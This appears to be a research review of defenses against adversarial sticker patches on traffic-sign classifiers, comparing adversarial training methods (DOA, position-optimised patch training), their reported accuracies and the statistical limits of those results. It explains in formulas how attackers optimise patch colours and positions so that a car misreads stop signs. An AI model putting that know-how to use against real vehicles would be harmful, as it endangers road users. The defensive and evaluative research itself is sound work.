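# Model-level defenses against adversarial patches on traffic signs

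## Sign classifiers, adversarial patches and how robustness is measured

An adversarial patch is a visible, bounded region of an image whose pixels an attacker sets freely to cause a wrong prediction. On a road, the patch is a printed sticker. When an attacker puts it on a stop sign, drivers still recognise the sign, but the neural network that labels signs for a car outputs a speed limit. Model-level defenses change the network, its training or the processing of its input, not the sign or the camera.

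Traffic signs became a popular test case partly because stickers are easy to print. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) also point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* that cars recognise signs from camera images alone, so a laser scanner cannot correct a misread sign.

### From road scene to class label

Sign recognition has two stages. A detector takes the whole camera frame and outputs boxes around the signs. A classifier then takes the contents of each box and outputs a label such as "stop" or "yield". Most attacks in the literature that Pavlitska and her co-authors surveyed target the classifier.

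The classifier's input is a crop resized to a fixed grid, often 32 by 32 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that makes 3,072 numbers, usually scaled between 0 and 1. The network, written f, combines them with its weights w (the numbers that training adjusts) and outputs one score per class. The predicted label is the class with the highest score, which *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) writes as $\hat{y} = \arg\max_r f_r(x)$. LISA-CNN, a small network that several sign studies attack or defend, has four layers. Three are convolutional: each slides small filters across its input and outputs grids of responses, called feature maps. The fourth turns those responses into class scores.

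Unlike a detector, which can miss a sign altogether, a classifier always outputs one of its classes, and experiments on classifiers assume a well-cropped sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) cropped their photographs by hand. On those crops, their best sticker attack made LISA-CNN output the attacker's chosen label every time in the lab. With a pseudo-random crop that kept most of the sign in view, the rate fell to 70%, although the label was still wrong in 90% of cases.

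Two datasets recur in this research, GTSRB and LISA. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, contains more than 50,000 cropped images of 43 classes of German signs, ranging from 15 by 15 to 250 by 250 pixels. LISA contains about 6,000 images of 47 types of United States signs, with very uneven numbers of images per type. In late 2025, Ji and colleagues still named both as common test sets for attacks.

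Because of the uneven spread, researchers use different subsets of LISA's signs. Eykholt and colleagues kept the 17 most common signs, and their LISA-CNN reached 91% accuracy. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, 2019) kept the 16 classes with the best image quality, partly to remove extremely blurry pictures, and the same architecture reached 98.69%. Raju and Lipasti (*BlurNet*, 2019) kept 18. A gap of a few percentage points between two papers' LISA results may be due entirely to the choice of signs.

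### The patch as a formula

The patched image is

$$\tilde{x} = (1 - m) * x + m * d$$

Here x is the original image, d is an image of the same size that holds the patch's colours, and m is the mask, a grid with ones where the patch goes and zeros elsewhere. The star multiplies two grids entry by entry. The formula keeps the original pixel where m is 0 and replaces it with the patch's pixel where m is 1. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) use this notation in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, as do Ji and colleagues.

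A patch attacker can change the pixels inside the mask by any amount, whereas in the older kind of adversarial example the attacker changes every pixel by an amount too small to notice. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a table, and a standard classifier labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table, the label became "toaster", with 99% confidence. They had optimised that one patch over many images, positions, sizes and rotations, so an attacker can use it without knowing the scene. They argue that a network which must choose a single label learns to pick out the most salient item in view, and that the patch is more salient than real objects. Rao and colleagues instead compute a new patch for every test image, which is a harder test for a defense.

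Papers usually give patch sizes in pixels, which mean little without the image size. The table below converts three common sizes. Its last column assumes a stop sign 76 centimetres high, the size Eykholt and colleagues attacked, cropped to its edges.

| Patch on a 32×32 image | Share of image area | Same share of a 224×224 image | Approximate width on the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 pixels | 2.4% | 35×35 pixels | 12 cm |
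| 7×7 pixels | 4.8% | 49×49 pixels | 17 cm |
| 8×8 pixels | 6.25% | 56×56 pixels | 19 cm |

### Finding the colours: projected gradient descent

Choosing d is an optimisation problem. The loss L measures how badly the network does on the true label y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class, and the attacker wants it to be large. Projected gradient descent (PGD) raises it in small steps. The attack starts from random colours and computes the gradient of L with respect to d, which gives, for each colour value, the direction of change that increases the loss. It then moves every value inside the mask by a fixed step a in that direction:

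$$d_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(d_t + a \, m * \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_d L(f(\tilde{x}_t; w), y))\big)$$

The clipping is the projection. If a red value stands at 0.97 and the step is 0.05, the update gives 1.02, which no pixel can hold, and the clip returns it to 1. In the older, faint attacks the projection is much tighter, since it pulls each pixel back to within a small distance of its original value. The loop runs for a set number of iterations, often from several random starts, and the attacker can keep the patch with the highest loss. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label lowers the loss for that label instead. (The loss on the true label climbs throughout; "descent" refers to the negative of the loss.)

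Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for using PGD as the reference attack. They restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses were similar, which suggested that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still treats PGD as the standard benchmark for defenses.

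The same search can serve the defender. Adversarial training means training a model on attacked images generated during training, with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem, and for patches the problem becomes

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{m,d} \; L\big(f((1-m)*x + m*d;\, w),\, y\big) \Big]$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the mask position and colours that most increase the loss for the current weights. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those patches, averaged over the training images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so PGD approximates the solution, and the model learns to resist only the patches PGD finds. The method is also slow, because with 30 PGD steps per image, each training update needs about 31 forward and backward passes instead of the usual one.

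### The RP2 stickers and the 40 stop signs

Much of the testing on signs goes back to Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2, an attack that Eykholt and colleagues circulated in 2017 and published at a vision conference in 2018. The attacker knows the model's weights and picks the wrong label in advance. The optimisation uses many photographs of the sign at different distances and angles, so that one set of stickers has to work in all of them, and a penalty term keeps the colours printable. To decide where the stickers go, Eykholt and colleagues first optimised a perturbation over the whole sign, with a penalty that favours changing few pixels, and then drew the mask where the changes were concentrated. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made LISA-CNN output "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 lab positions and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a moving car.

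Later tests of defenses borrow parts of this. Wu and colleagues used the same mask, a collection of small rectangles, but simulated the stickers on digital images instead of printing them and testing from a car. They also counted any wrong label as a success for the attacker, rather than requiring a specific one. They argue that a defense should do at least as well against real stickers, which must also work from different viewpoints. That seems reasonable, provided the simulated attack is close to full strength.

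They test on 40 stop signs from their LISA validation data, following Eykholt and colleagues. Raju and Lipasti also test on 40 stop signs, from the RP2 code repository. The two sets probably contain the same pictures, though neither paper confirms it.

A classifier that output "stop" for every input would score 100% on a test set made only of stop signs, with or without stickers. The result on the 40 signs therefore needs to be reported alongside the accuracy on unattacked signs of every class.

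### What the accuracy figures measure

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under one particular attack. Attack success rate is the share of test images on which the attack changes the prediction.

Papers compute the attack success rate differently, and the choice can greatly affect the result. Raju and Lipasti count any changed prediction. Eykholt and colleagues consider only images that the model classified correctly without the attack, and count those that it then assigns to the attacker's target class. In their attack on a Right Turn sign, the success rate was 73.33%, or 11 of 15 photographs. The model misclassified the other four as "Yield" or "Added Lane", so its robust accuracy was zero.

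Robust accuracy is always measured against a particular attack, and a stronger attack can lower it. Wu and colleagues' undefended LISA-CNN correctly classified 17 of the 40 stop signs after 10 iterations of the sticker attack, 13 after 100 iterations, and 10 after 1,000.

Rao and colleagues found a worse case on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of everyday objects. One of their models, trained on randomly placed patches, had an error rate of 16.4% under a 10-iteration attack and 16.8% under a 50-iteration attack, which suggested that the attack had levelled off. But the error rose to 37.9% at 500 iterations and 57.2% at 1,000. An early plateau is therefore weak evidence that a patch attack has reached its full strength. Mądry and colleagues had seen the loss flatten after a small number of steps, but they were studying faint changes to whole images.

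An attack can be made stronger by running it for longer or by giving the attacker more knowledge of the model. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attack works without it, for instance by computing patches on a substitute model in the hope that they transfer to the target. Eykholt and colleagues justify the white-box setting by arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer a close approximation of a car's model, and that designers of defenses need to know what a powerful attacker can do.

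Even a white-box attack can target the classifier alone and ignore the defense around it. Suppose a defense blurs the image before the classifier receives it. A patch computed against the classifier alone may fail because the blur destroys its fine pattern, while a patch optimised against the blur and the classifier together might still work. An attack designed against the whole defended system is called an adaptive attack. Raju and Lipasti accept that any defense without a proof needs this test, which often means rewriting the attacker's loss function for each new defense.

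A failed attack shows only that one search, with one budget and one loss function, did not find a patch that works. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best possible patch, and the true figure may be far lower.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the same unknown quantity. It is the share of test images for which a proof shows that no patch within stated limits can defeat the defense, whatever algorithm produced the patch. Certified recovery guarantees that the defense outputs the correct label despite any such patch. *PatchCleanser* (2021) does this by masking the image twice. The weaker certified detection guarantees only that the defense either outputs the correct label or raises an alarm.

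A certificate's guarantee depends on its stated limits. For example, a certificate for one square patch covering 2.4% of the image, anywhere in it, holds for every pattern in that square. It also covers any smaller sticker that fits inside such a square, because an attacker can leave some of the pixels unchanged. It does not cover a larger square or two separate squares. The RP2 mask consists of several rectangles, so the certificate applies to it only if a single square of the certified size encloses them all. The recent patch of Ji and colleagues, with success rates of up to 90%, is a ring that follows the outline of the sign, so no small square can contain it. A certificate can also be sound but too weak to be useful. Rao and colleagues judged an early one insufficient for many practical applications, even against patches of 2×2 or 5×5 pixels.

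### How much 40 images can show

On the 40 stop signs, one image is worth 2.5 percentage points. Suppose a defended classifier gets 36 of them right under attack. Its robust accuracy is 90%, but the 40 signs are a sample, and what matters is the share of all such signs that it would get right. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, puts that share at

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

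with p = 0.9, n = 40 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is roughly 77% to 96%. A rival defense with 32 correct has an interval of about 65% to 90%, which overlaps the first over much of its length. Comparing the two defenses sign by sign would be more sensitive, but that takes per-image results, which a summary percentage does not contain. Even a perfect 40 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of 91%.

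The calculation treats the signs as independent draws, so the real uncertainty would be larger if several photographs showed the same physical sign. Wu and colleagues ran one defense that gave inconsistent results with five random seeds and averaged the results, which is why they report figures such as 64.5% that don't correspond to a whole number of signs out of 40. Averaging reduces the noise from the defense's randomness, but not the uncertainty from testing only 40 signs. The interval also covers only how the defense would perform on more signs under the same attack, and a better attack can push the figure below the interval's lower bound.

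## Training on adversarial rectangles: the 2019 stop-sign experiments

In 2019 the two leading methods for making image classifiers robust were adversarial training with PGD, as proposed by Mądry and his co-authors, and randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the input. Both assumed an attacker who alters the whole image slightly. Wu and colleagues tested both against the RP2 stickers on LISA stop signs, and both performed poorly. They then kept adversarial training but replaced the faint changes across the whole image with one small rectangle of arbitrary colours. They called this method Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA).

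### Whole-image defenses against stickers

In whole-image adversarial training, a cap ε limits how far the attacker can move each colour value, here on a scale of 0 to 255. With ε = 8, a value of 100 can change to anything from 92 to 108. Wu and colleagues trained LISA-CNN with caps of 4 and 8, but training made no progress with a cap of 16. They therefore also tried a curriculum, in which they started with a cap of 4 and repeatedly doubled it up to 32, continuing from the same model each time.

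Most of these models did little better than the undefended one. The best, trained using the curriculum with a cap of 16, correctly classified 17 of the 40 stop signs (42.5%) under the 1,000-iteration sticker attack, compared with 10 (25%) for the undefended network.

Randomized smoothing wraps a classifier f in a vote. It makes many copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to each, and outputs the label that f gives most often:

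$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The network also trains on noisy images so that it can still classify them. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies per image, and their best setting on the stop signs was σ = 0.25, which shifts each colour value by roughly a quarter of its range from 0 to 1. A faint adversarial change is small compared with this noise, so the noisy copies look much the same with or without it and the vote hardly changes. This can be proved, but only for adversarial changes of limited length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes).

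Measured by L2 norm, the change a sticker makes to an image is far too large for randomized smoothing. A 7×7-pixel square contains 147 colour values, and if the attacker moves each by half its range, the norm is √147 × 0.5, or about 6. When Wu and colleagues attacked the same smoothed network with changes spread over whole images of every sign type, the largest changes they tested had a norm of 3 and cut accuracy to 14.75%.

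Smoothing did better against the stickers than that figure would suggest, classifying 62.5% of the stop signs correctly after 1,000 attack iterations. The stickers have to stay in fixed places, which probably helps. The result may also be a lucky case, because on a face recognition task in the same study, where the attacker draws on the frames of glasses, accuracy with smoothing was below 20% even under relatively weak attacks.

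Wu and colleagues considered two explanations for the failures. Large perturbations might be too hard to train against, or the networks might have learned to resist the wrong kind of attack. Their evidence favours the second. Under a whole-image attack with a cap of 8, the best curriculum model classified 86.76% of all signs correctly, against 24.65% for the undefended network, but little of that robustness carried over to stickers.

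The negative result also holds on GTSRB-CNN, a classifier for German signs that Eykholt and his co-authors had also attacked. Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*. Without a defense, the network classified 5% of stop signs correctly under the sticker attack. Whole-image adversarial training raised this to 50% at best, again with a perturbation cap of 16, but at that setting the network misread one in eight unattacked stop signs.

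### A grey square, then PGD

Adversarial training against patches needs an attack that chooses both the position and the colours. A thorough attack runs PGD at every position and keeps the patch that produces the highest loss. A 7×7 square moved two pixels at a time across a 32×32 image has 169 possible positions. At 30 PGD steps per position, the attack takes 5,070 gradient computations for one training image, and it must be repeated whenever the weights change.

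The rectangular occlusion attack of Wu and colleagues first places a plain grey square at each position in turn and records the network's loss on the true label. This search takes one forward pass per position and no gradients. The attack then keeps the square at the position with the highest loss and runs PGD on the colours inside it. In the version with the best sticker results, PGD takes 30 steps of 8 units each. Each colour value can change by at most 127.5, half the colour range, so a value that starts at mid-grey can reach anything from black to full brightness.

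Even the grey search is slow if the network has to process 169 images, so there is a shortcut. The attack computes the gradient of the loss once, on the unaltered image, and gives each possible square R a score:

$$s(R) = \sum_{i \in R} \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

A high score means that small changes to those pixels would change the loss a lot. The attack tries the grey square only at the 10 positions with the highest scores. The score is a rough estimate of the square's effect, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and the square is a large one. Still, the estimate seems fairly good. In *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, Li and Ji (2021) tested both versions against an undefended LISA-CNN with 7×7 patches. The exhaustive search succeeded 89.4% of the time and the gradient-based search 87.3%.

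Li and Ji also object to using a grey square to choose the position, because the best place to hide part of a sign may not be the best place for a finished pattern, which can add misleading detail as well as cover something up. Their own attack, which chooses position and colours together, had a 91.3% success rate against an undefended network, about two percentage points higher than the two-step search.

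DOA is adversarial training with this attack. Wu and colleagues trained for only five epochs (passes over the training images), at a low learning rate. Any wrong label counts as a success for the attack, so the defender doesn't need to guess which wrong label an attacker wants. After training, DOA adds no computation, because the car runs the same LISA-CNN with different weights. Each image needs one pass, whereas randomized smoothing needs 1,000.

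### Results on the 40 stop signs

The table below shows Wu and colleagues' comparison, with the best settings they found for each method. The DOA rows use 7×7 squares and 30 PGD steps. The first column of figures covers unattacked validation images from all 16 classes, and the others cover stop signs with stickers.

| Model | Clean accuracy, all classes | 10 attack iterations | 100 iterations | 1,000 iterations |
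|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.69% | 42.5% | 32.5% | 25% |
| Whole-image adversarial training | 96.95% | 57.5% | 45% | 42.5% |
| Randomized smoothing | 98.22% | 70% | 64.5% | 62.5% |
| DOA, exhaustive search | 92.51% | 92% | 92% | 90.5% |
| DOA, gradient shortcut | 95.82% | 85% | 85.5% | 84% |

DOA performs best against attacks by a wide margin, but it makes more errors on ordinary signs. Of the 1,148 validation images, the undefended network misclassifies 15, DOA with the gradient shortcut 48, and DOA with the exhaustive search 86. Wu and colleagues describe DOA's accuracy on the full task as roughly 95%, which fits the gradient version but is too high for the version that scored 90.5%.

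Both versions still classify all 40 stop signs correctly when there are no stickers, so the extra mistakes are on other signs. Wu and colleagues don't break down the mistakes by class, so it's unclear whether the network is biased towards "stop".

The 90.5% is also the best of 16 results. Wu and colleagues tried two rectangle shapes, two search methods and four numbers of PGD steps, and tested every combination on the same 40 signs. Robust accuracy after 1,000 attack iterations was as follows.

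| Rectangle and search | 7 PGD steps | 20 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10×5, exhaustive | 71% | 85% | 82.5% | 73.5% |
| 10×5, gradient | 78% | 80.5% | 81% | 81.5% |
| 7×7, exhaustive | 85% | 79% | 90.5% | 88.5% |
| 7×7, gradient | 79.5% | 83% | 84% | 81.5% |

The average is 81.5%, which is probably a better guess at what a repeat of the experiment would give. Even the worst of the 16 beats randomized smoothing, so the claim that rectangles are better to train on than faint whole-image changes holds on this test. The evidence that one setting is better than another is much weaker. More PGD steps should make the training attack stronger, yet going from 7 steps to 20 lowered the exhaustive 7×7 result by six points, and going from 20 to 30 raised it by more than eleven.

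(Figures such as 90.5% suggest that these are averages over several runs too, though Wu and colleagues mention repeated runs only for randomized smoothing.)

Developers who want to use the method cannot rely on clean accuracy to choose its settings. The exhaustive 10×5 models with 20 and 50 steps have clean accuracies of 95.86% and 95.87%, but their accuracies differ by 11.5 percentage points when the stop signs have stickers on them. A developer would need one set of attacked signs to choose the settings and a separate set to produce the final figure.

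The sticker attack was white-box, and DOA adds nothing outside the classifier, so an attack computed on the DOA weights targets the whole defense. However, the attacker could choose only the stickers' colours. Their positions came from the RP2 mask, which Eykholt and his co-authors had designed for an undefended network, and the weak spots may be elsewhere after DOA training. Accuracy barely changes between 10 and 1,000 attack iterations, but this does not establish that the attack had reached its full strength, because the patch attack of Rao and her co-authors also levelled off before it did most of its damage. As Wu and colleagues argue, using digital stickers favours the attacker, but this does not make up for being unable to move the mask.

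### Patches covering up to a quarter of the image

Wu and colleagues ran a second test that covered other sign types. Following Brown and his co-authors, they designed universal patches, each meant to make the classifier label any sign as one chosen class. They designed each patch using only 15 images, one from each class other than the target. They pasted the patch at random positions and rotations onto the validation signs, leaving out those of the target class. The table gives the share of signs still classified correctly, by patch area. DOA here uses 7×7 squares, the gradient shortcut and 30 steps.

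| Patch area | Undefended | Whole-image adversarial training | Randomized smoothing | DOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.38% | 96.77% | 95.39% | 94.69% |
| 5% | 75.87% | 86.93% | 83.28% | 90.68% |
| 10% | 58.62% | 70.21% | 68.17% | 88.41% |
| 15% | 40.68% | 66.11% | 53.86% | 81.79% |
| 20% | 33.10% | 51.13% | 48.79% | 72.30% |
| 25% | 22.47% | 40.77% | 33.10% | 58.71% |

DOA trained the network on squares covering about 5% of the image, and the network loses only another two points of accuracy when the patch is twice that size. This is good evidence that it learned something more general than resistance to one size of square. It also makes it unlikely that the stop-sign result came only from a bias towards "stop".

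A universal patch is a weak attack, however. When one covered 5% of the area, the undefended network still classified three out of four signs correctly. When Li and Ji computed a 7×7 patch separately for each image, the same kind of network classified roughly one in ten correctly. Someone who wants to deface a particular stop sign can photograph it first and design a sticker for it, so the image-specific attack seems closer to the real threat. Wu and colleagues trained their sign models on this attack but do not report how the models perform against it.

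The largest patches in the table do some of their damage simply by covering the sign, whatever their colours. A patch covering 25% of a 32×32 image is 16 pixels wide and can hide most of a sign's symbol. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, measured the effect of covering alone on German signs. A blank 9×9 square, about 8% of the image, lowered a normally trained network's accuracy by about 3% when it lay at the border. Over the centre, it raised the error to between 50% and 59%. The numbers will differ for American signs and randomly placed patches, but a row for blank patches would have shown how much of the drop to 58.71% was due to covering alone.

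The results also come from different models, and no single setting was best at both tests. The 7×7 model with exhaustive search, which scored 90.5% against stickers, gets 82.93% with patches of 10% of the area, not 88.41%. The 10×5 model with exhaustive search and 50 steps was second worst of the 16 against stickers but scored highest of any DOA model at that patch size, with 90.42%.

### The 2021 rerun on a German-sign classifier

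Gürel and colleagues trained DOA again, on GTSRB-CNN, to get baselines for a system that checks a sign's label against its shape and content. Their data had 12 types of German sign, with 14,880 training images at 32×32 pixels. A second version replaced the German stop signs with American ones from LISA. They trained DOA once with 5×5 squares and once with 7×7, and tested both on stop signs with the RP2 stickers.

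With 5×5 squares, the network correctly classified 95% of unattacked stop signs and 90% of those with stickers. With 7×7 squares, the size that had given Wu and colleagues their best result, it got 57.5% and 32.5%. If the test set again had 40 signs, which fits the percentages, the network classified 36 stickered signs correctly with 5×5 squares and 13 with 7×7. Chance in the choice of signs cannot explain a gap that large.

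The larger square may hide too much. The training attack puts it where it does the most harm, and if it covers the pictogram that distinguishes two warning signs, the image no longer shows which label is correct. The centre-square errors that Saxena and colleagues measured make this plausible for German signs in general. It is a poor explanation for stop signs, however, because a stop sign with 5% of the image covered still has its octagon and most of its letters.

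Other results from the rerun also suggest that the failure was not general. In the tests that covered all 12 classes, the 7×7 model had a clean accuracy of 97.27%, almost the same as the 5×5 model's 97.43%. Gürel and colleagues may have trained separate models on the two versions of their data, in which case only the model trained on American stop signs failed. Either way, the problem was specific to stop signs. Wu and colleagues had seen a similar case with whole-image training. Their curriculum model with a cap of 32 was right on 65.63% of the full validation set, but they dropped it from the stop-sign experiment because it misclassified more than 90% of the clean images.

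The 7×7 failure would be easy to catch before running any attack, because a developer who checked clean accuracy for each class would see 57.5% on stop signs and discard the model. Choosing the rectangle size is harder because the defender must set it during training, without knowing how large a sticker the attacker will use, and a size that suited one network and dataset was useless on another.

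The rerun also showed a side effect on faint whole-image changes, which DOA is not guaranteed to protect against. On LISA, DOA helped a little. With changes capped at 8, the DOA models of Wu and colleagues kept between 39% and 47% accuracy, against 24.65% for the undefended network. On GTSRB-CNN, DOA reduced accuracy, and the larger square reduced it more. Under the same cap, the undefended network kept 43.13%, the 5×5 model 28.76% and the 7×7 model 9.75%. An attack that works through JPEG compression gave the same ordering, with 55.74%, 41.13% and 23.46% at its weaker setting.

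Ordinary bad conditions made much less difference. In simulated fog, the undefended network classified 76.23% of signs correctly, and the two DOA models 73.95% and 73.41%. With altered contrast, the 5×5 model was nearly five percentage points more accurate than the undefended one.

### Stickers the attacker can move

Li and Ji also tested DOA on the LISA stop signs, but they used the same mask as Wu and colleagues, so the attack was no stronger. After 1,000 iterations of the sticker attack, DOA kept 90.8% accuracy with the exhaustive search and 82.8% with the gradient shortcut. These results are consistent with the original, but it isn't clear that Li and Ji trained new models. In their table of whole-image attacks on signs, all ten DOA figures match those of Wu and colleagues to the first decimal, which would be unlikely if the networks were newly trained. They also attacked DOA with patches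 computed for each image, at 10% of the area, but only on faces, where it kept between 86% and 89%.

In *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, Shua, David and Sharif (2024) ran a more demanding test on signs while looking for changes to the signs themselves that would make them harder to attack. They first tried RP2 at its published positions, but it rarely succeeded, so they combined it with the position search from the rectangular occlusion attack. Their version places several square stickers, each where a plain-coloured square raises the loss most, and then optimises all their colours without restricting them to black and white.

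At every total area tested, this attack with four stickers lowered a DOA-trained network's accuracy more than any other attack in the comparison, including the single optimised square. When the stickers covered about 5% of the image, the area used in DOA training, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 (a common 18-layer network) fell from 95.81% to 67.53%. MobileNet, a smaller network designed for phones, fell from 92.50% to 45.28%. Splitting the same area into four pieces put the attack outside what the training had covered.

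These figures can't be used to correct the 90.5% directly. Shua and colleagues used seven types of sign, none of them a stop sign, and several differ only in a small pictogram, such as "no overtaking" and "no overtaking by trucks". The images were synthetic, and those in the test set came from only four photographed scenes. The paper also gives no result for an undefended network under the four-sticker attack, so the size of DOA's benefit is unknown. But the attack is simple, and Wu and colleagues released their code. Running the attack on their LISA models would show how much of the 90.5% depends on stickers staying where the mask puts them.

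Shua and colleagues also had trouble with training. It took 8.17 hours on one graphics card, compared with 1.25 hours for a whole-image method on the same data. DOA training failed altogether on VGG, an older and plainer network. Where it worked, robust accuracy varied so much between runs that they trained five models for each sign design they compared. Given that variation, the collapse of the 7×7 model in 2021 could be the result of one bad run. Gürel and colleagues give only one figure for each square size, so checking this would require several runs per size.

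## Training on patches whose position is also optimized

The training attack in DOA chooses the patch's position using a plain grey square, then optimises the patch's colours. In 2020 Rao and colleagues trained networks against an attack that keeps moving the patch while optimising its colours. They used all 43 classes of GTSRB and gave each test image its own patch, a test that Wu and colleagues had not reported for their sign models.

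### How the patch moves

The attack starts with random colours in an 8×8 square, which covers 6.25% of a 32×32 image. Each iteration takes one PGD step on the colours and then tries sliding the patch, colours included, by two pixels. For each direction v in a set D, the attack runs the network on the shifted patch and records the loss:

$$L_v = L\big(f((1 - m_v) * x + m_v * d_v;\, w),\, y\big)$$

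Here $m_v$ and $d_v$ are the mask and the colours after the shift. The patch moves in the direction with the largest $L_v$ if that loss is higher than the loss at the start of the iteration, and otherwise stays where it is. At the end, the attack keeps the patch with the highest loss it found.

(The starting loss dates from before the colour step, which usually raises the loss by itself. So the patch can move even when staying put would have been better, and the search wanders more than a strict uphill climb would.)

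Rao and colleagues compared four versions of the attack. In the fixed version, the patch sits three pixels from the top and left edges of every image. In the random version, it is placed at random and doesn't move. Random-direction search tries moving the patch in one random direction at each iteration, which requires one extra forward pass. Full search tries up, down, left and right, which requires four.

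The position search is local, so a patch that starts on the left of a sign won't reach a weak spot on the right if the loss dips in between. Restarting from other random positions partly makes up for this.

### Half of every batch stays clean

In the min-max problem of Mądry and his co-authors, the network trains only on attacked images. Rao and colleagues added a second term for ordinary ones:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{m,d} \; L\big(f((1-m)*x + m*d;\, w),\, y\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x;w),\, y)\big]$$

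Each batch of 100 images has 50 with a patch and 50 without, so the loss rises if the network gets worse at recognizing clean signs. Rao and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 (a 20-layer network from the same family as the ResNet-18 above) from scratch on 35,600 sign images for 200 epochs. The training attack ran for 25 iterations with no restarts.

The normally trained network misclassified 2.7% of clean signs, and the other variants misclassified between 2.0% and 2.7%. DOA had lowered LISA-CNN's accuracy on clean signs by three to six percentage points. Rao and colleagues suggest that patched images look so unlike clean ones that training on them doesn't affect performance on clean images. They note that when a network trains on faint changes to the whole image, mixing in clean images reduces the loss of accuracy but doesn't eliminate it.

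### Robust error on German signs

For the final test, Rao and colleagues attacked each of 1,273 GTSRB images 33 times, using 1,000 iterations in three attempts and 100 in the other 30. An image counted as an error if any attempt succeeded or if the network misread the clean image. The table gives this robust error (100% minus robust accuracy), with training methods in the rows and attacks in the last four columns. "Random colours" means training on randomly placed squares of noise, with no optimisation.

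| Training | Clean error | Fixed patch | Random position | Random-direction search | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.7% | 12.5% | 95.4% | 98.3% | 98.8% |
| Random colours | 2.0% | 6.7% | 69.2% | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Fixed patch | 2.1% | 3.0% | 85.6% | 92.3% | 93.9% |
| Random position | 2.1% | 3.4% | 11.3% | 15.6% | 16.4% |
| Random-direction search | 2.4% | 3.1% | 7.6% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
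| Full search | 2.7% | 3.3% | 7.4% | 10.6% | 10.6% |

The best models keep close to 90% robust accuracy against a patch that fools the normal network on nearly every image. With 1,273 images, the sampling error is under two percentage points either way.

The fixed-patch column shows that testing with the patch in only one position can be misleading. Even the undefended network correctly classifies seven images out of eight with a patch near the corner, probably because much of that area is background when the sign is round or triangular. A developer who trained and tested on this one position would report 3.0% robust error for a network that fails on 93.9% of signs once the patch can move. Fixed-patch training did even worse against moving patches than training on squares of random colours. Training with patches in many places seems to matter more than making their colours adversarial.

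Moving the patch during training lowers the robust error from 16.4% to 10.4%, a difference of about 76 images. The random-direction search does as well as the full search and takes less computation. Rao and colleagues trained one model per setting, so it is not clear how much of the gain would remain if the training were repeated.

 When they gave the random-position model 50 training iterations instead of 25, its error under full search went up, from 16.4% to 20.0%.

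That retraining was part of a comparison in which every training attack used 50 forward passes. This is enough for 50 colour steps with no search, 25 with random-direction search, or 10 with full search. The random-direction model stayed at 10.4%, while the full-search model rose to 23.2%, which is worse than the model trained with no search. Ten colour steps are evidently too few, even when the patch is well placed.

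Rao and colleagues also attacked the robust sparse Fourier transform, a defense that rebuilds the input image from a limited number of frequency components to remove the patch. Its robust error under full search was 90.2%, or 79.6% when it worked block by block. The defense was no better than training on random colours.

### More steps, different ranking

Rao and colleagues measured the effect of attack effort only on CIFAR-10, the dataset of object photographs where the apparent plateau described in the opening section occurred. The table gives robust error against randomly placed patches that don't move.

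| Training | 10 steps, 3 starts | 100 steps, 3 starts | 1,000 steps, 3 starts | 100 steps, 30 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Random colours | 54.7% | 93.8% | 97.5% | 99.4% |
| Fixed patch | 31.2% | 43.3% | 73.9% | 71.2% |
| Random position | 16.4% | 18.1% | 57.2% | 33.0% |

The attacks in the last two columns both use 3,000 gradient steps per image. Three long runs do far more damage than 30 short ones against the random-position model, but slightly less against the model trained on random colours. A tester can't know in advance which attack will work better on a given network, so there is good reason to run both and count the model's worse result for each image, as Rao and colleagues did for their main figures.

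A weak attack can also hide which defense is better. With 50 steps and three starts, a patch with full position search produced errors of 25.7% on the random-position model, 26.0% on the random-direction model and 24.4% on the full-search model, so position search during training seemed to offer little benefit for the computing time it used. With the full 33 attempts, the errors were 63.3%, 62.8% and 45.1%, and the full-search model was clearly more robust.

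Even that ranking depends on the training budget. The random-position model with 50 training steps had an error of 35.7% under the same strong attack, so doubling the colour steps helped more on CIFAR-10 than any position search. On GTSRB, the same change had made results slightly worse.

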